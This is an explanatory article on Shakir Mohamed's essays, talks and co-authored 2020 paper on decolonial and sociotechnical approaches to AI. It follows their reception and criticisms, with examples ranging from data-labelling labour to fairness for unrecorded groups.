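# Shakir Mohamed's public talks and interviews on decolonial and responsible AI

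## Who Shakir Mohamed is and how he first approached decolonisation, 2018 to 2019

Shakir Mohamed is a South African researcher in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which computers learn patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. He works in London as a director for research at Google DeepMind, one of the largest AI laboratories. Since 2018 he has argued in essays, talks and interviews that AI research has inherited habits of thought from colonial rule, and that researchers should study the technology together with the society around it.

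He trained as an engineer at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, took a doctorate in statistical machine learning at Cambridge, and held a research fellowship in Vancouver before joining DeepMind in 2013, when it was still a small startup. Much of his technical work is on generative models, which learn how data arise and can then produce new examples. He has also worked on weather and climate, and on predicting organ damage in hospital patients. He helps to run the field he criticises, and was general chair of one of its main conferences in 2021 and co-chair of another in 2022.

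The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, lists Mohamed as a director for research at Google DeepMind. In July 2026, so did the page *Shakir Mohamed* from CIFAR, the Canadian research institute that funded his Vancouver fellowship. His other current roles are harder to confirm. The CIFAR page still listed him as chair of the international scientific committee that advises on Canada's national AI strategy, though by his own account that term ran only to 2025. Both biographies also mention an honorary chair at University College London and a fellowship at Cambridge, but these may have lapsed, since Mohamed's own dates for them end in 2024.

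In 2017 he co-founded the Deep Learning Indaba, a non-profit organisation that takes its name from a Zulu word for a gathering. According to its *About Us* page, it aims for Africans to be "active shapers and owners" of advances in AI, not just observers of them. In *Strengthening African Machine Learning*, Mohamed (2017) reported that the field's leading conference, then called NIPS, had accepted no paper in 2016 with an author at an African research institution, and none in the previous ten years. American institutions had more than 1,000 authors at the 2016 conference. He noted that the count left out rejected papers, other conferences and Africans who work abroad, a group that includes Mohamed himself. Almost 300 people from 22 African countries came to the first Indaba, a week of teaching in Johannesburg in September 2017. The organisation has held annual gatherings since and has chosen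 Nigeria for 2026. It also supports smaller events in individual countries.

Colonialism is the rule of one people over the land, labour and institutions of another. Coloniality means the patterns of power and knowledge that outlast colonial rule, such as the standing of English in South African universities. Jansen (2023), in *The problem with decolonisation*, points out that in three decades of democracy nobody has protested against English as a language of instruction, even while students were demanding a decolonised education. Decolonisation is the return of land and self-rule to colonised peoples. Applied to knowledge, it means questioning Europe or the West as the default point of reference, and much of the dispute below is about whether this second use should be called decolonisation. A sociotechnical approach treats a technology and the society around it as one system, in which each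 shapes the other. For instance, a sociotechnical study of a hiring program would cover its error rate, the recruiters who use it and the past decisions it learned from.

### The essay of October 2018

Mohamed published "Decolonising Artificial Intelligence", a post of about 1,300 words, on his blog in October 2018. He starts by saying that the AI people believe to be global is confined to a few places and a few people. He asks how it could be made truly global, and predicts that one answer will be a call to decolonise the field. He understands that call because, he says, scientists who think of themselves as sceptical and forward-looking sometimes work from values they never examined, repeat selective histories, and assume that everyone needs and welcomes what they build.

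He then distinguishes two senses of decolonisation. For land and nations, it restores ownership of oneself, which he, following the anticolonial writer Frantz Fanon, considers a precondition for creating new forms of life. For knowledge, it restores self-confidence. He makes this second sense more concrete with three views from a 2017 book by Jonathan Jansen, a South African education scholar, about the crisis in the country's universities.

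In one view, decolonisation means no longer using Europe as the reference point. For the Kenyan writer Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o, that meant refusing to treat English as the unassailable language of teaching. Mohamed suggests that technologists could choose problems from their own localities and not always from Silicon Valley. In a second view, it means keeping existing knowledge but adding other histories and methods, giving them real weight and not inviting new voices in only to leave them at the margins. In the third, it means questioning settled knowledge by asking where any accepted body of ideas came from, whose interests it supports and what it leaves out. Mohamed thinks this view is the most relevant to AI researchers.

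Ajani sets out all six of Jansen's conceptions in *Decolonising Teacher Education Curriculum in South Africa*. Mohamed leaves out three: encounters with "entangled" knowledges (African and European thought that history has already mixed), the Africanisation of Western knowledge, and the repatriation of occupied knowledge. He gives no reason for the selection, but it tilts the essay towards versions that a working scientist could adopt without anybody having to return anything.

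He does not fully endorse even these. He describes himself as "conflicted" between thinking decolonisation irrelevant to AI and thinking it the critical habit that a responsible community of designers needs. Part of his doubt is practical. Researchers already work on fairness, accountability, transparency and safety, under those names and close to the technical questions, so he is unsure what the new word would add. His essay links to a project on decolonising AI that rather supports this doubt, because the serious problem it addresses can be described without mentioning colonies. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, which ran the project, describes a vicious cycle in which too few kinds of people build AI, the systems learn from data that reflect existing injustice, and the results make the injustice worse.

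### Why "not a metaphor" is a hard objection

His other doubt comes from *Decolonization is not a metaphor* (2012), which he quotes. Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang were writing about American education, where they had noticed colleagues speaking almost casually of decolonising schools, methods and students' thinking, often without mentioning Indigenous peoples.

Tuck and Yang start from the kind of colonialism found in the United States. In external colonialism, the coloniser takes resources and people to build wealth elsewhere. Internal colonialism is the control of people within a nation's borders, through prisons, policing and segregation, for example. In settler colonialism, the coloniser comes to stay and so needs the land. Tuck and Yang conclude that decolonisation in a settler country must involve giving back all of the land, and not just symbolically. Other good causes may even work against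 this. When a civil rights movement wins a minority its fair share of national wealth, that wealth was made by settlers from land they took. Tuck and Yang therefore insist that "decolonization doesn't have a synonym".

They also call the metaphor a "move to innocence", a way for those who benefit from colonisation to feel less guilty while keeping what they have. Two of the six moves they list fit talk about technology uncomfortably well. One is colonial equivocation, which means calling every form of oppression colonisation, until the word no longer refers to anyone's particular land or claim. The other is treating a change of mind as the whole task. Tuck and Yang see some value in critical teaching and accept Fanon's point that decolonising the mind is a first step, but they argue that the new awareness does not disrupt settler colonialism until somebody gives up stolen land.

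This applies to software. A company can rebalance its training data, hire more widely and add Fanon to its reading list, and still own everything it owned before. If those changes count as decolonising AI, the word has become a way for the company to praise itself.

Mohamed calls Tuck and Yang's objection an important clarification, but he addresses only the milder half of it, the worry that using decolonisation as a placeholder for every kind of social justice drains the word of meaning. He does not address their stronger complaint, which is about who keeps the land. Later in the essay he proposes to learn from and reuse the methods by which people restored "land and life" after colonial rule, which is the kind of borrowing Tuck and Yang distrust. He signs the essay "Shakir, decolonising the mind".

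Tuck and Yang's own article contains a partial reply. They say that decolonisation takes different forms in different settings, and that where colonialism was mainly extractive, it could involve the colonised seizing imperial wealth. Their examples of what external colonialism takes include workers and the minerals in high-tech devices. A claim about who owns the data, machines or profits of AI would therefore be much closer to their literal meaning of decolonisation than a claim about researchers' attitudes. Even so, they consider a fight over stolen resources anticolonial but not necessarily decolonising. South Africa complicates this further. Jansen calls it a classical settler colony, but one whose constitution recognises the settlers' descendants as full South Africans, and he doubts that the language of decolonisation fits the country neatly.

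### The word that decolonisation replaced

Mohamed's sharpest complaint in the essay is that decolonisation was becoming a substitute for transformation. "Transformation" has been the official word for change in South Africa since apartheid, and he takes it to mean deep social, institutional and personal responsibility for change. He fears that talk of decolonisation delays that work. He also dislikes how often people use the word to identify an enemy, and asks for "simpler language" that keeps a social problem close to its scientific and technical basis.

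Mohamed saw decolonisation as a distraction, but the students who had made the word famous saw it as a stronger demand than transformation. Jansen traces it to the protests of 2015, first against a statue of Cecil Rhodes at the University of Cape Town and then over fees. One student told Jansen that they had "realised that transformation is not enough" and that decolonisation became the new theme.

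Later evidence supports Mohamed's view that the word "decolonisation" is vague. Jansen and a colleague interviewed more than 200 academics at ten South African universities and found that they made up their own meanings for it. Some thought extra tutoring for disadvantaged students counted as decolonising, and others thought good teaching did. Five years on, people at all ten universities said the curriculum had changed little or not at all. The researchers also found ten radical teaching projects that predated the protests and seldom used the word. But it would be a stretch to blame the word for the lack of change. Jansen puts more weight on accreditation rules, academics' freedom to decide what they teach, and the fact that most students wanted a degree that led to a job. A campaign for "transformation" would have faced the same accreditation rules. Jansen also credits the protesters with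 making South Africans more aware of the colonial history before apartheid.

### Does openness secure self-ownership?

Despite his hesitation, Mohamed ends the essay by applying the idea to AI. He cites the investor Kai-Fu Lee's warning that most countries may have to bargain with whichever of China or the United States supplies their AI software, and end up economically dependent on it. Mohamed sees this as a colonial future, and he also worries about empires built on owning data. He takes from decolonisation the importance of self-ownership and of protecting it. He says AI researchers already have the basis for this protection in open-source software, open data, open-access science, accessible tools, and continued work on fairness, privacy and safety.

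Open code helps against the danger Lee describes. A government or university that can download, inspect and change a program has less need to bargain with the supplier, and a student in Accra can read the same paper as a student in Boston. But running the program takes computing power, and training a large model from scratch takes even more. Anyone who rents that power from abroad depends on a new supplier instead.

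Mohamed had evidence of this from the Indaba a year earlier. He listed infrastructure constraints, squeezed funding, skills shortages and inadequate public policy among the reasons for Africa's absence from the main conference. He also recommended that future gatherings set aside money so that participants could run their exercises on GPUs, the specialised chips used for machine learning. One participant wrote that their department had no staff who knew the subject. In the essay, Mohamed describes AI researchers as already active in the open-source and open-data movements, so some openness existed while African institutions had no accepted papers, but it was not enough. Indian institutions also had no accepted papers in 2006 but averaged about 20 authors a year by 2017, and China's rise was steeper. The 2017 report does not isolate the cause, but it suggests learning from those countries'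 strategies for strengthening their research communities.

Another difficulty with open data is that anyone may use it, and those with the most computing power can use it most. A community that publishes recordings of its language may find that a foreign company builds the first profitable product from them. Openness without computing power gives people access to AI, which is worth having but falls well short of the self-ownership Mohamed wanted.

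### Two talks in 2019

Mohamed's emphasis had shifted by the time he spoke at TEDxLSTM in Liverpool in 2019. He built his talk, *Machinery of Grace*, around a poem by Michael Donaghy that likens a harpsichord piece by Purcell to a racing bicycle, both of which stay balanced only by moving. Mohamed uses "grace" to mean the balance between new technology and its effects on people. His examples of its absence include face recognition that fails on black faces and recruitment software that discriminates against women.

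He then supports his complaint about geography with numbers. Britain, Germany and the United States have around 4,000 researchers per million people, South Africa has 400, and Ghana about 40. These figures cover researchers of every kind, and he offers them only as a rough proxy, but a hundredfold gap would still be large even if they were well off. He also points out that large organisations in developing countries exist solely to label data cheaply for highly profitable use elsewhere. He accepts that such work can support economic development, but together the two facts suggest to him a "technological colonialism" in which others take resources, talent and money and leave little behind.

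He recommends transformation to counter it, and tells the audience that transformation "lives in the mundane", in everyday encounters and small decisions. He wants a new critical practice of machine learning, whose practitioners would check whether a problem needs complex technology at all, admit that mathematics alone cannot settle social questions, and remember that a tool that helps in one place can do harm in another. He also wants support for grassroots organisations, and gives the Indaba as an example. The terms "decolonisation" and "open source" do not appear in the text of the talk.

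This is a convincing answer to the shortage of researchers, since the Indaba trains people and connects them. It does much less for the workers who label data. Their problem is what the contract pays and who keeps the product, and making engineers more reflective doesn't change either of those.

He returned to the word "decolonising" at the end of the year in a talk called "Decolonising Artificial Intelligence" at a one-day meeting in Oxford on 10 December. The programme of the Oxford Internet Institute's *Intercultural Digital Ethics Symposium* (2019) lists a keynote on decolonising AI, almost certainly his, alongside sessions on digital labour and on "ethics dumping", the export of ethically dubious research to places with weaker protections. He was probably well into a much longer treatment of the subject by then, since Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) give 16 January 2020, five weeks later,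 as the date they submitted *Decolonial AI*.

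## The 2020 paper and the interviews that made it public

"Decolonial AI" appeared in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* on 12 July 2020. Mohamed wrote it with William Isaac, a colleague at DeepMind, and Marie-Therese Png, a doctoral student at Oxford who had advised the United Nations on technology. All three contributed equally. Their arguments are far more confident than those in Mohamed's 2018 essay. They maintain that any account of power in AI is incomplete without colonial history, and they propose a field of decolonial AI, which would use decolonial theory to find and correct colonial patterns in the technology.

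The paper covers only what they call structural decolonisation, which undoes the arrangements of power, language and thought that colonial rule left behind. This kind of decolonisation alone would not satisfy Tuck and Yang. The three views of decolonising knowledge from the 2018 essay reappear, now named "decentring", "additive-inclusive" and "engagement". The engagement view, which in 2018 meant questioning settled knowledge, in the paper also means putting the needs of marginalised people at the centre of research and design.

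### Using history to see ahead

"Sociotechnical" foresight means anticipating how today's choices will shape the future of a technology and its society together. Mohamed and colleagues want to draw this foresight from history. A researcher would first learn how colonial rulers took territory, exploited labour and the natural environment, and directly controlled social structures, then look for the same features in a present-day AI project. Mohamed and colleagues call a case a "site of coloniality" when it involves an inequality that can be historically connected to colonial rule.

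Mohamed and his co-authors also borrow the distinction between metropoles, which are centres of power, and peripheries, which have less power and contest the metropole's authority. A metropole can be a country or, today, a technology company. They warn that careless use of this distinction reduces people's lives to "West and the rest".

Such foresight might have caught a flaw in an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm relied on how much each patient's care had cost, and it rejected African-American patients at a higher rate than white patients. A developer who knew the history of unequal health care might have guessed that low spending can reflect poor access to doctors rather than good health.

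But it took a statistical study to expose the problem, and most of the other cases in the paper are also harms that somebody had already documented. Mohamed and colleagues do not predict how an unreleased system will go wrong. Their paper shows that colonial history can be used to organise known harms, but not that a team trained in this history would notice something that a team running ordinary bias tests would miss.

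### Three kinds of harm

Algorithmic oppression is the unjust treatment of one group and the favouring of another through automated systems. One example is hate-speech detection software that marks Black and queer slang as "toxic". Researchers had written a good deal about such failures by 2020, mostly with American examples. Mohamed and colleagues add face recognition in Singapore, predictive policing in New Delhi, and national identity systems in India and Kenya. They hope that comparing these cases will move the debate beyond North American and European ideas of identity and harm.

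Algorithmic exploitation means taking unfair advantage of people, often already marginalised ones, for the benefit of the industry around an algorithm. Mohamed and colleagues' main example is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. It tested its tools on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because both countries had weaker data protection laws than Britain, and it intended to use them later in American and British elections. Mohamed and colleagues compare this to the British Empire's use of its colonies as laboratories for new medical practices. Only the Nigerian campaign could have been a test for Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union or Donald Trump's first election, since both votes took place in 2016. The legal point still holds, because in both countries the company did things that stricter laws would have hindered in Britain.

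Mohamed and his co-authors also count the cheap data labelling he had described in Liverpool as exploitation. They call it "ghost work" and note that many of the people who do it live in former colonies.

Algorithmic dispossession happens when rules and policies concentrate power, assets or rights in the hands of a few. At the 2019 G20 summit, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on international data flows because they did not see their interests represented in it. Their refusal is good evidence about who writes the rules but weaker evidence of dispossession, because the three governments kept whatever they would have given up by signing.

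These categories of harm are not sharply separated. New Zealand's use of predictive software in child welfare, which initially targeted Māori, appears under both oppression and exploitation. When the three authors restated their argument in the magazine Boston Review in 2021, they moved the flagging of queer slang from oppression to dispossession. Such overlaps and shifts hardly matter if the categories are meant to prompt questions, but they would make it hard to count harms or compare companies.

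### What a researcher would do on Monday morning

Mohamed and colleagues call their proposals "tactics" and say that tactics do not lead to a conclusive solution. Still, readers could start putting parts of the paper into practice right away.

Mohamed and colleagues take the term "critical technical practice" from Philip Agre, an AI researcher who described it in 1997. Agre wanted people who build systems to question the assumptions behind them as part of their work. Mohamed and colleagues contrast this with leaving the questions to a separate impact assessment. For example, a researcher who predicts hospital outcomes could break the results down by race, gender and type of insurance, as a study they cite did for deaths and psychiatric readmissions. Before choosing a mathematical definition of fairness, the researcher could ask whom that definition protects. The paper leaves open what happens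 if the answer is uncomfortable. A researcher who finds that the system protects the hospital's budget at the patients' expense may have no power to stop the project.

"Decolonial AI" uses the term "reverse tutelage" for learning in both directions between centre and periphery, based on the observation that colonial powers often took lessons from the people they ruled. Documentation is the easiest way to start. A researcher can write a data sheet stating what a dataset contains and leaves out, or a similar model card for a finished system. In one example, people affected by software that scored comments for toxicity exposed its limitations, and the developers documented improvements in later releases. Design takes longer because it involves the people a system will affect, perhaps through a citizens' jury. The paper also calls for intercultural dialogue but gives no procedure for it.

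Mohamed and colleagues concede that a critical outlook may not have been why anyone invented these methods. This damages their argument more than they admit, because a team can complete a data sheet without speaking to anyone outside its own building, and so without learning anything from the periphery.

The renewal of political communities is the paper's least specific tactic. It involves moving from benevolence to solidarity, and researchers could start right away by offering time or money to a grassroots group such as Data for Black Lives or the Deep Learning Indaba. They could also try contrapuntal analysis, the literary critic Edward Said's method of reading a dominant account alongside the ones it pushes aside, but the paper contains no worked example for an AI system. The paper also recommends friendship and political love but gives no practical first steps for either.

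The tactics do not directly address the pay and contracts of data labellers. The closest they come is a mention, under policy, of protection against exploitative data practices, which is mainly a job for governments.

### How the argument reached the public

The paper came out seven weeks after a police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, and journalists read it in that light. Karen Hao covered it that July for MIT Technology Review in *The problems AI has today go back centuries* (2020), which the blog cybertechmag reposted. She begins with the Rhodes protests of 2015 and writes that they provoked Mohamed to ask what colonial legacies existed in his own research. She adds that in 2018 he called on researchers to decolonise AI. Mohamed (2018) had only predicted such a call, and her article leaves out his mixed feelings about it.

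Hao's version of the tactics is easier to follow than the original. She says researchers should think about where a system will be used and stay involved after writing the code, listen to marginalised groups, and give those groups the resources to start their own AI work. She is also more concrete about ghost work, which she says goes to the Philippines, Kenya and India because they have cheap English-speaking workforces, a result of American and British colonial rule. But her article explains "decolonial" AI as AI that is more "inclusive and beneficial", a description that probably no technology company would object to.

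Png went further in Engadget's *DeepMind and Oxford University researchers on how to 'decolonize' AI*, saying that she and her co-authors were arguing for "a proper ceding of power". To her, decolonising meant dismantling technology that deepens inequality for marginalised communities. She was unsure what a decolonial AI would look like, including whether it would mean building a non-Western idea of fairness into an algorithm. Neither article quotes an interview with Mohamed, so the first public explanations came mostly from his co-authors.

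Mohamed's own interview came in October, when Charrington (2020) spoke to him for 54 minutes on the machine learning podcast TWIML, in *Decolonizing AI with Shakir Mohamed*. The programme notes list "the distinction between decolonizing AI and ethical AI" among the subjects, along with the origin of the Indaba. They do not explain the distinction, but the paper gives a fairly clear idea of how Mohamed and his colleagues saw it. Ethical AI often starts by writing down principles. The Asilomar principles of 2017, for instance, concentrated on autonomous weapons and the safety of very advanced systems. Mohamed and colleagues complain that those guidelines did not consider whose values they represented, or recognise that such risks affect conflict zones in developing countries first. A decolonial approach would involve asking who wrote the principles and who can enforce them. It would also favour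 "pluriversal" ethics, in which several traditions meet and none is the default.

### What "AI for good" assumes

Two weeks after the podcast, Mohamed published *Imaginations of Good* (2020), the text of a talk to TechAide, a charitable conference on using AI for social good. He opens with the punch card, an early tool for sorting large amounts of data. Drawing on the historian Edwin Black, he describes how Nazi Germany used the new statistical machinery to organise genocide. He blames the pursuit of accuracy, efficiency and profit in science without regard to what the work was for.

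He then sets out four complaints about "AI for good". Projects may be researchers' pet interests with no real intention of having an impact, or they may promise prosperity on very little evidence. Some are a cover for collecting data and making money, and many never define "good". He thinks strong evidence supports all four complaints, and he suggests addressing them by starting projects with a specific mission. His examples include Amnesty International's use of satellite images to document the destruction of villages and AirQo's air quality forecasts, which use data from low-cost sensors at 65 locations in Uganda.

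To keep a team honest about its project's mission, Mohamed recommends a theory of change, a planning tool that charities use. The team draws a diagram that starts from present conditions and traces each step by which a programme will lead to its intended result. At each step the team decides what to measure and identifies who benefits and whom it is ignoring. This is the easiest of Mohamed's 2020 proposals to put into practice, because a team could draw the diagram in an afternoon. It might discover that nothing connects its model to anybody's health or income.

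In the second half of the talk, he examines the assumptions behind the whole enterprise. He lists five attitudes, among them the belief that people with knowledge should build technology on behalf of people without it. He traces these attitudes partly to colonialism, which he calls "amongst the last and largest missions undertaken under the banner of 'good'". This is a problem for the first half of his talk, because colonial administrators had a clear mission too. A theory of change would have required them to state it and measure the results, but it would not have given the colonised a veto. The important question is who chooses the mission. He proposes dialogue, wider participation and support for grassroots groups, but doesn't say who decides when those involved disagree.

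His closing example is stronger because an African organisation chose the problem. The Indaba had set a challenge on leishmaniasis, one of the neglected tropical diseases, which together affect about 1.4 billion people, mostly poor. Its partners included Zindi, an African data science competition platform, and the World Health Organization. Mohamed asks the audience why such neglect exists, a question about colonial history that a medical researcher can act on.

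### Attention and objections

Altmetric, a company that tracks online attention to research, ranked the paper by Mohamed and colleagues 87th on its list of the most discussed and shared research of 2020. That is high for an article in a philosophy journal, though it doesn't show that readers agreed with the paper.

Two weeks after Mohamed and colleagues published the paper, Royer (2020) wrote sympathetically about it in *Research summary* for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, but thought the theory had to become comprehensible to developers. She also noted that the paper did not contain concrete ways for marginalised groups to influence decisions. In March 2024 the Data Ethics Club, a discussion group that includes data scientists and lecturers, made a similar complaint, finding some of the paper's language "quite thick". Its members thought the tactics effective to an extent and wanted to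 use them, but doubted that their jobs would let them. They said that academics who spend too long doing things properly fall behind less scrupulous ones, and that a product manager may control only a single button. They concluded that some regulation from above was necessary.

Mohamed and his co-authors address part of this criticism in a much more plainly written Boston Review article, a response to the economist Daron Acemoglu. They write that "consciousness raising alone is insufficient" and ask for better documentation, higher standards in data annotation, and ways for outsiders to audit AI systems safely. They also warn that companies may present ordinary labelling work as participation. They address the incentives that worried the Data Ethics Club less fully, since they still expect the industry to actively rebalance risks and benefits but do not explain why it would.

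Other scholars doubt that AI can be decolonised from within. Adams (2021), writing from South Africa in *Can artificial intelligence be decolonized?*, criticises AI ethics as a colonial way of reasoning. She places the question of whether AI can be decolonised outside both current AI practice and existing criticism of it. Mustafa Ali, whose earlier work on decolonial computing the 2020 paper cites, is similarly ambivalent in *Decolonising Computing?*. He objects to the assumption that everything can be decolonised and wants people to justify each attempt.

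Their doubts point to a real inconsistency in the paper. Mohamed and colleagues describe universal ethics as limited and colonial, yet in their abstract they promise to align AI research with "established ethical principles". If decolonial theory ends up helping companies meet principles they had already accepted, the companies have absorbed it. Hao's phrase "inclusive and beneficial" suggests how easily this can happen, even when a reporter is careful and no one acts in bad faith.

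The authors' employment makes the worry sharper. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, and according to VentureBeat's *DeepMind researchers propose rebuilding the AI industry on a base of anticolonialism*, Png had been an intern in its ethics team. Their formal reply is a disclaimer that the opinions are personal. The paper describes technology corporations as metropoles, which plainly includes Google, but the companies it names as wrongdoers are Cambridge Analytica and the data firm Palantir, and it never discusses DeepMind or Google. This does not make the argument wrong, and people inside a laboratory may know best where its blind spots are, but the authors did not try their method on the metropole they knew best. Activists outside the companies have emphasised different things. In Stanford HAI's *Movement to Decolonize AI*, Sabelo Mhlambi discusses the Decolonial AI Manyfesto, a statement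 he helped to draft, which calls for historically marginalised groups to "decide and build" their own technological futures.

### The paper in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still read the paper and build on it. A reading group at Mila, the Montreal AI institute, discussed the harms and tactics it describes in May 2025 (*Critical Science RG*, 2025). *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), on designing AI auditing tools with teachers in Hawai'i, cites it. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) draws on it to argue that speech software which favours colonial languages over Indigenous ones can extend colonial government into digital systems. This may be a better case than any in the original paper, because colonial governments used language as an instrument of rule and the historical link is therefore direct. It also suggests a test of foresight. If colonial history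 has an effect of its own, software should perform worse on languages that colonial governments suppressed than on other languages with as many speakers and as much funding.

The most serious recent objection comes from India, in *Beyond Categories of Caste* (2026), a study of caste bias in AI image generators that responds to later work by Png on AI governance. It agrees that imperial legacies deserve scrutiny, but points out that caste discrimination is older than colonialism. It warns that upper-caste nationalists are already using decolonial language to present their own hierarchy as authentic Indian tradition, and recommends combining decolonial and anti-caste thought.

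The objection also applies to the 2020 paper. Mohamed and colleagues describe class inequality and patriarchy as global systems "rooted in colonial history", although both existed long before European empires. In several of their examples of oppression, including the policing system in New Delhi, the government of a former colony is watching its own citizens. They warn against simple binaries and advise drawing on other critical theories, which leaves room for such cases. But a developer in Delhi who looked only for the effects of British rule could miss the caste bias in the data.

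## Taking the argument to technical researchers, 2021 to 2022

On 14 May 2021 Mohamed gave a talk, *Our Power as Technical Designers*, to a machine learning reading group at Cambridge. In the abstract he promised to explore what positive change means and then what responsible AI might be. He called the talk "both a conversation and a provocation", as he had his "AI for good" talk the previous October. That spring he, Isaac and Png published their reply to Daron Acemoglu in Boston Review. They doubted that economic productivity was the right measure of shared prosperity, and wanted to count dignity, wider rights and new forms of political community as well.

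His most ambitious talk of 2021 was *Generating Reality*, a keynote on 8 June at NAACL, a large conference on language technology. He told the audience he had been nervous because he was not a "card carrying member" of their field. So he started with generative models, which he knows very well, and tried to move from there to colonial history.

### From probability to history

Mohamed divides generative machine learning into models, inference and algorithms. A model describes how data could have arisen, often with the help of hidden quantities that nobody measured. If x is the data and z the hidden quantities, the usual way to write this is

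p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz

The probability of the data is the average of its probability under each possible hidden state, weighted by how likely each state is. Inference means calculating the unknown distributions, such as how probable each z is for a given x. An algorithm combines a specific model with a specific inference method.

He then says that every dataset comes from a real process, and that the modeller's job is to discover and emulate it. With language, that process includes people who had something to say, could write it down, and put it where a company would later collect it. A modeller who is serious about the process must therefore study the society that produced the data, and also its history, because past mistreatment affects what people record today. This is a better opening for engineers than anything in "Decolonial AI", since they can follow it without first accepting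 any decolonial theory.

The argument works well when a model moves to a new place. Suppose software learns from a city hospital's records to predict which patients will miss appointments, and is then used in a rural district. City patients may miss appointments because of work, and rural patients because the bus did not come. The records look alike, but reminders would help only the city patients. Someone who had asked why patients miss appointments could anticipate this problem.

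The argument works less well for a modeller who only wants realistic output. Many different hidden processes can give the same p(x), so a program can write fluent text without representing the true causes of the text it learned from. Mohamed accepts that useful models leave out much of the real process. The general principle is therefore not enough to persuade this modeller. Mohamed would also have to show that leaving society out does damage in the case at hand, which he often could.

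The step from "study history" to "study colonial history" needs more support. The British Empire helps explain why so much of the web is in English, but so do American wealth, the location of the first internet companies and the number of people online in each country. Colonialism influenced some of these too, so it is causally relevant, but it may not be the best explanation. To show that it is, Mohamed would need to compare places with different colonial pasts but similar wealth and internet access. He lists colonialism's continuing effects, including national borders and English as the language of science, then leaves the audience "the coloniality of NLP" (natural language processing, their own field) as an exercise. These effects are a good reason to investigate, but he does not report any findings.

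Mohamed's wording at NAACL was slightly more cautious than in print. In Boston Review, he and his co-authors trace AI's documented harms to mistreatment and inadequate protections "rooted in the colonial project". He used nearly the same sentence in the keynote but left out the quoted phrase, and introduced colonialism a little later as the source of researchers' attitudes.

### Wind, rain and reindeer

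Weather data should be a hard case for this argument, since weather itself has no colonial history. Mohamed (2021) addressed this problem in *ML for Net Zero*, a keynote at a climate workshop on 23 July. He began by conceding, unusually for a machine learning talk, that existing technology could meet the challenges of climate change almost entirely. Machine learning could still help meet them faster, for example by forecasting wind up to 36 hours ahead so that grid operators can plan around it.

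Mohamed agreed that many environmental measurements avoid the social problems of other data, but warned researchers not to take too much comfort from this. Smart grids regulate how people behave, and energy poverty already falls hardest on poor and racialised people. In northern Norway, wind farms and their roads have disturbed reindeer migration and dispossessed the Indigenous Sámi. He also feared that rich countries would share green technology as reluctantly as they had shared vaccines.

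The Sámi case is one of his best because the dispute is over land itself, as Tuck and Yang would require. But it concerns where companies put turbines, not how the wind data arose. His argument here rests on the consequences of technology, so it is separate from his NAACL argument and easier to defend.

In the same talk, Mohamed drew on a Royal Society policy project he had worked on to describe a "control loop for the planet", in which digital simulations of turbines, railways and power grids would guide changes to the real ones. This vision fits awkwardly with his criticisms. He stressed that people would work closely with these systems, then asked whose idea of the planet the project reflected, but he didn't answer the question.

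### The five attitudes

In the last part of the NAACL keynote, as in his "AI for good" talk, Mohamed lists five attitudes for researchers to examine in their own work. One is knowledge transfer, the assumption that expertise is concentrated in a few centres and must spread outwards. A laboratory would make this assumption if it sent staff to teach a course at a hospital in Kampala without asking what the doctors there had already tried. Another is benevolence, or building things on other people's behalf, as a charity would if it designed a farming app without consulting any farmers.

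Portability is the belief that a technique that works in one place will work anywhere. A team that used an American fairness test in India, with its American racial categories, would learn nothing about caste. Quantification is the belief that statistics are the only way to understand the world. A clinic that judged its chatbot by the number of questions it answered might never learn that patients had stopped asking the embarrassing ones. The fifth attitude, the standard of excellence, is the view that the leading laboratories are a model for everyone else's future. A student in Dakar who works on Wolof speech would encounter it if reviewers wanted results in English first.

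This list is practical and short enough to go through in a project meeting. His colonial explanation for these attitudes is weaker. Colonial officials certainly held them, but a ministry in any capital city might hold them too when it plans for its own villages, so the resemblance does not establish where today's engineers got them. He does not need to establish this, because a team that never consulted the farmers has made a mistake wherever its attitude came from.

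### The patient's "friend"

Mohamed dedicated the keynote to Dr Sindi van Zyl, a South African doctor and activist who had died of COVID-19 that April. Van Zyl had described on Twitter a consultation with a 65-year-old woman, who said she was not in a relationship because her husband had died 15 years earlier. Van Zyl then asked whether she had a "friend". The woman said she did, that they would "visit" mostly at the end of the month, and that they sometimes used condoms.

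Van Zyl worked this out because she knew that older women in South Africa have "friends" rather than boyfriends. Mohamed took the exchange to show how much meaning can lie in what people leave unsaid, and he accused his field of "a bias for speech over silence". He doubted that any system of the time could make real use of this kind of context, even one trained on all possible language data.

Language models have improved a great deal since then, and a current one would very probably explain the exchange correctly. But this is an easy test, because van Zyl's written version puts quotation marks around "friend" and "visit", and the mention of condoms makes the meaning clear. Her skill was in hearing a "no" and thinking to ask again in words the patient could accept. There is little direct evidence on whether current models can do that with older South Africans in the languages they speak at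 home, and general progress in AI doesn't settle it.

The example also partly undermines his point about data, because a model could learn the local meaning of "friend" from enough local conversations. But these are conversations between patients and doctors about sex, and collecting them in bulk would put the patients' privacy at risk.

### Fairness when nobody has recorded the group

Tomasev, McKee and colleagues (2021), four DeepMind researchers including Mohamed, had already worked through a similar problem in *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics*. Unobserved characteristics are traits, such as sexual orientation, that are missing from data or that nobody can properly measure. Standard fairness tests cannot handle them. One common test, demographic parity, requires that

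P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the same for every group a

where Ŷ = 1 is a favourable decision and A is the group a person belongs to. If an employer's software puts 30% of straight applicants on the shortlist, it should also put 30% of gay applicants there. Without a record of who is gay, nobody can calculate either figure.

Leaving sexual orientation out of the data does not make hiring software fair. Tomasev and colleagues cite a study in which people gave significantly lower scores to CVs that contained items associated with queerness. Software trained on such scores could learn the same prejudice, and the employer would have no data on sexual orientation to help detect it.

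Data on sexual orientation and gender identity are sometimes missing only because nobody thought to ask for them, but disclosure can be dangerous. Some countries punish homosexuality, and the police in some of them use dating apps to trap people. Several former British colonies inherited these laws from colonial penal codes. Even in safer countries, a voluntary survey may reach only a fraction of the people it is about, which biases the results. Sexual orientation and gender identity can also change over time and between social settings, so fixed categories may not fit.

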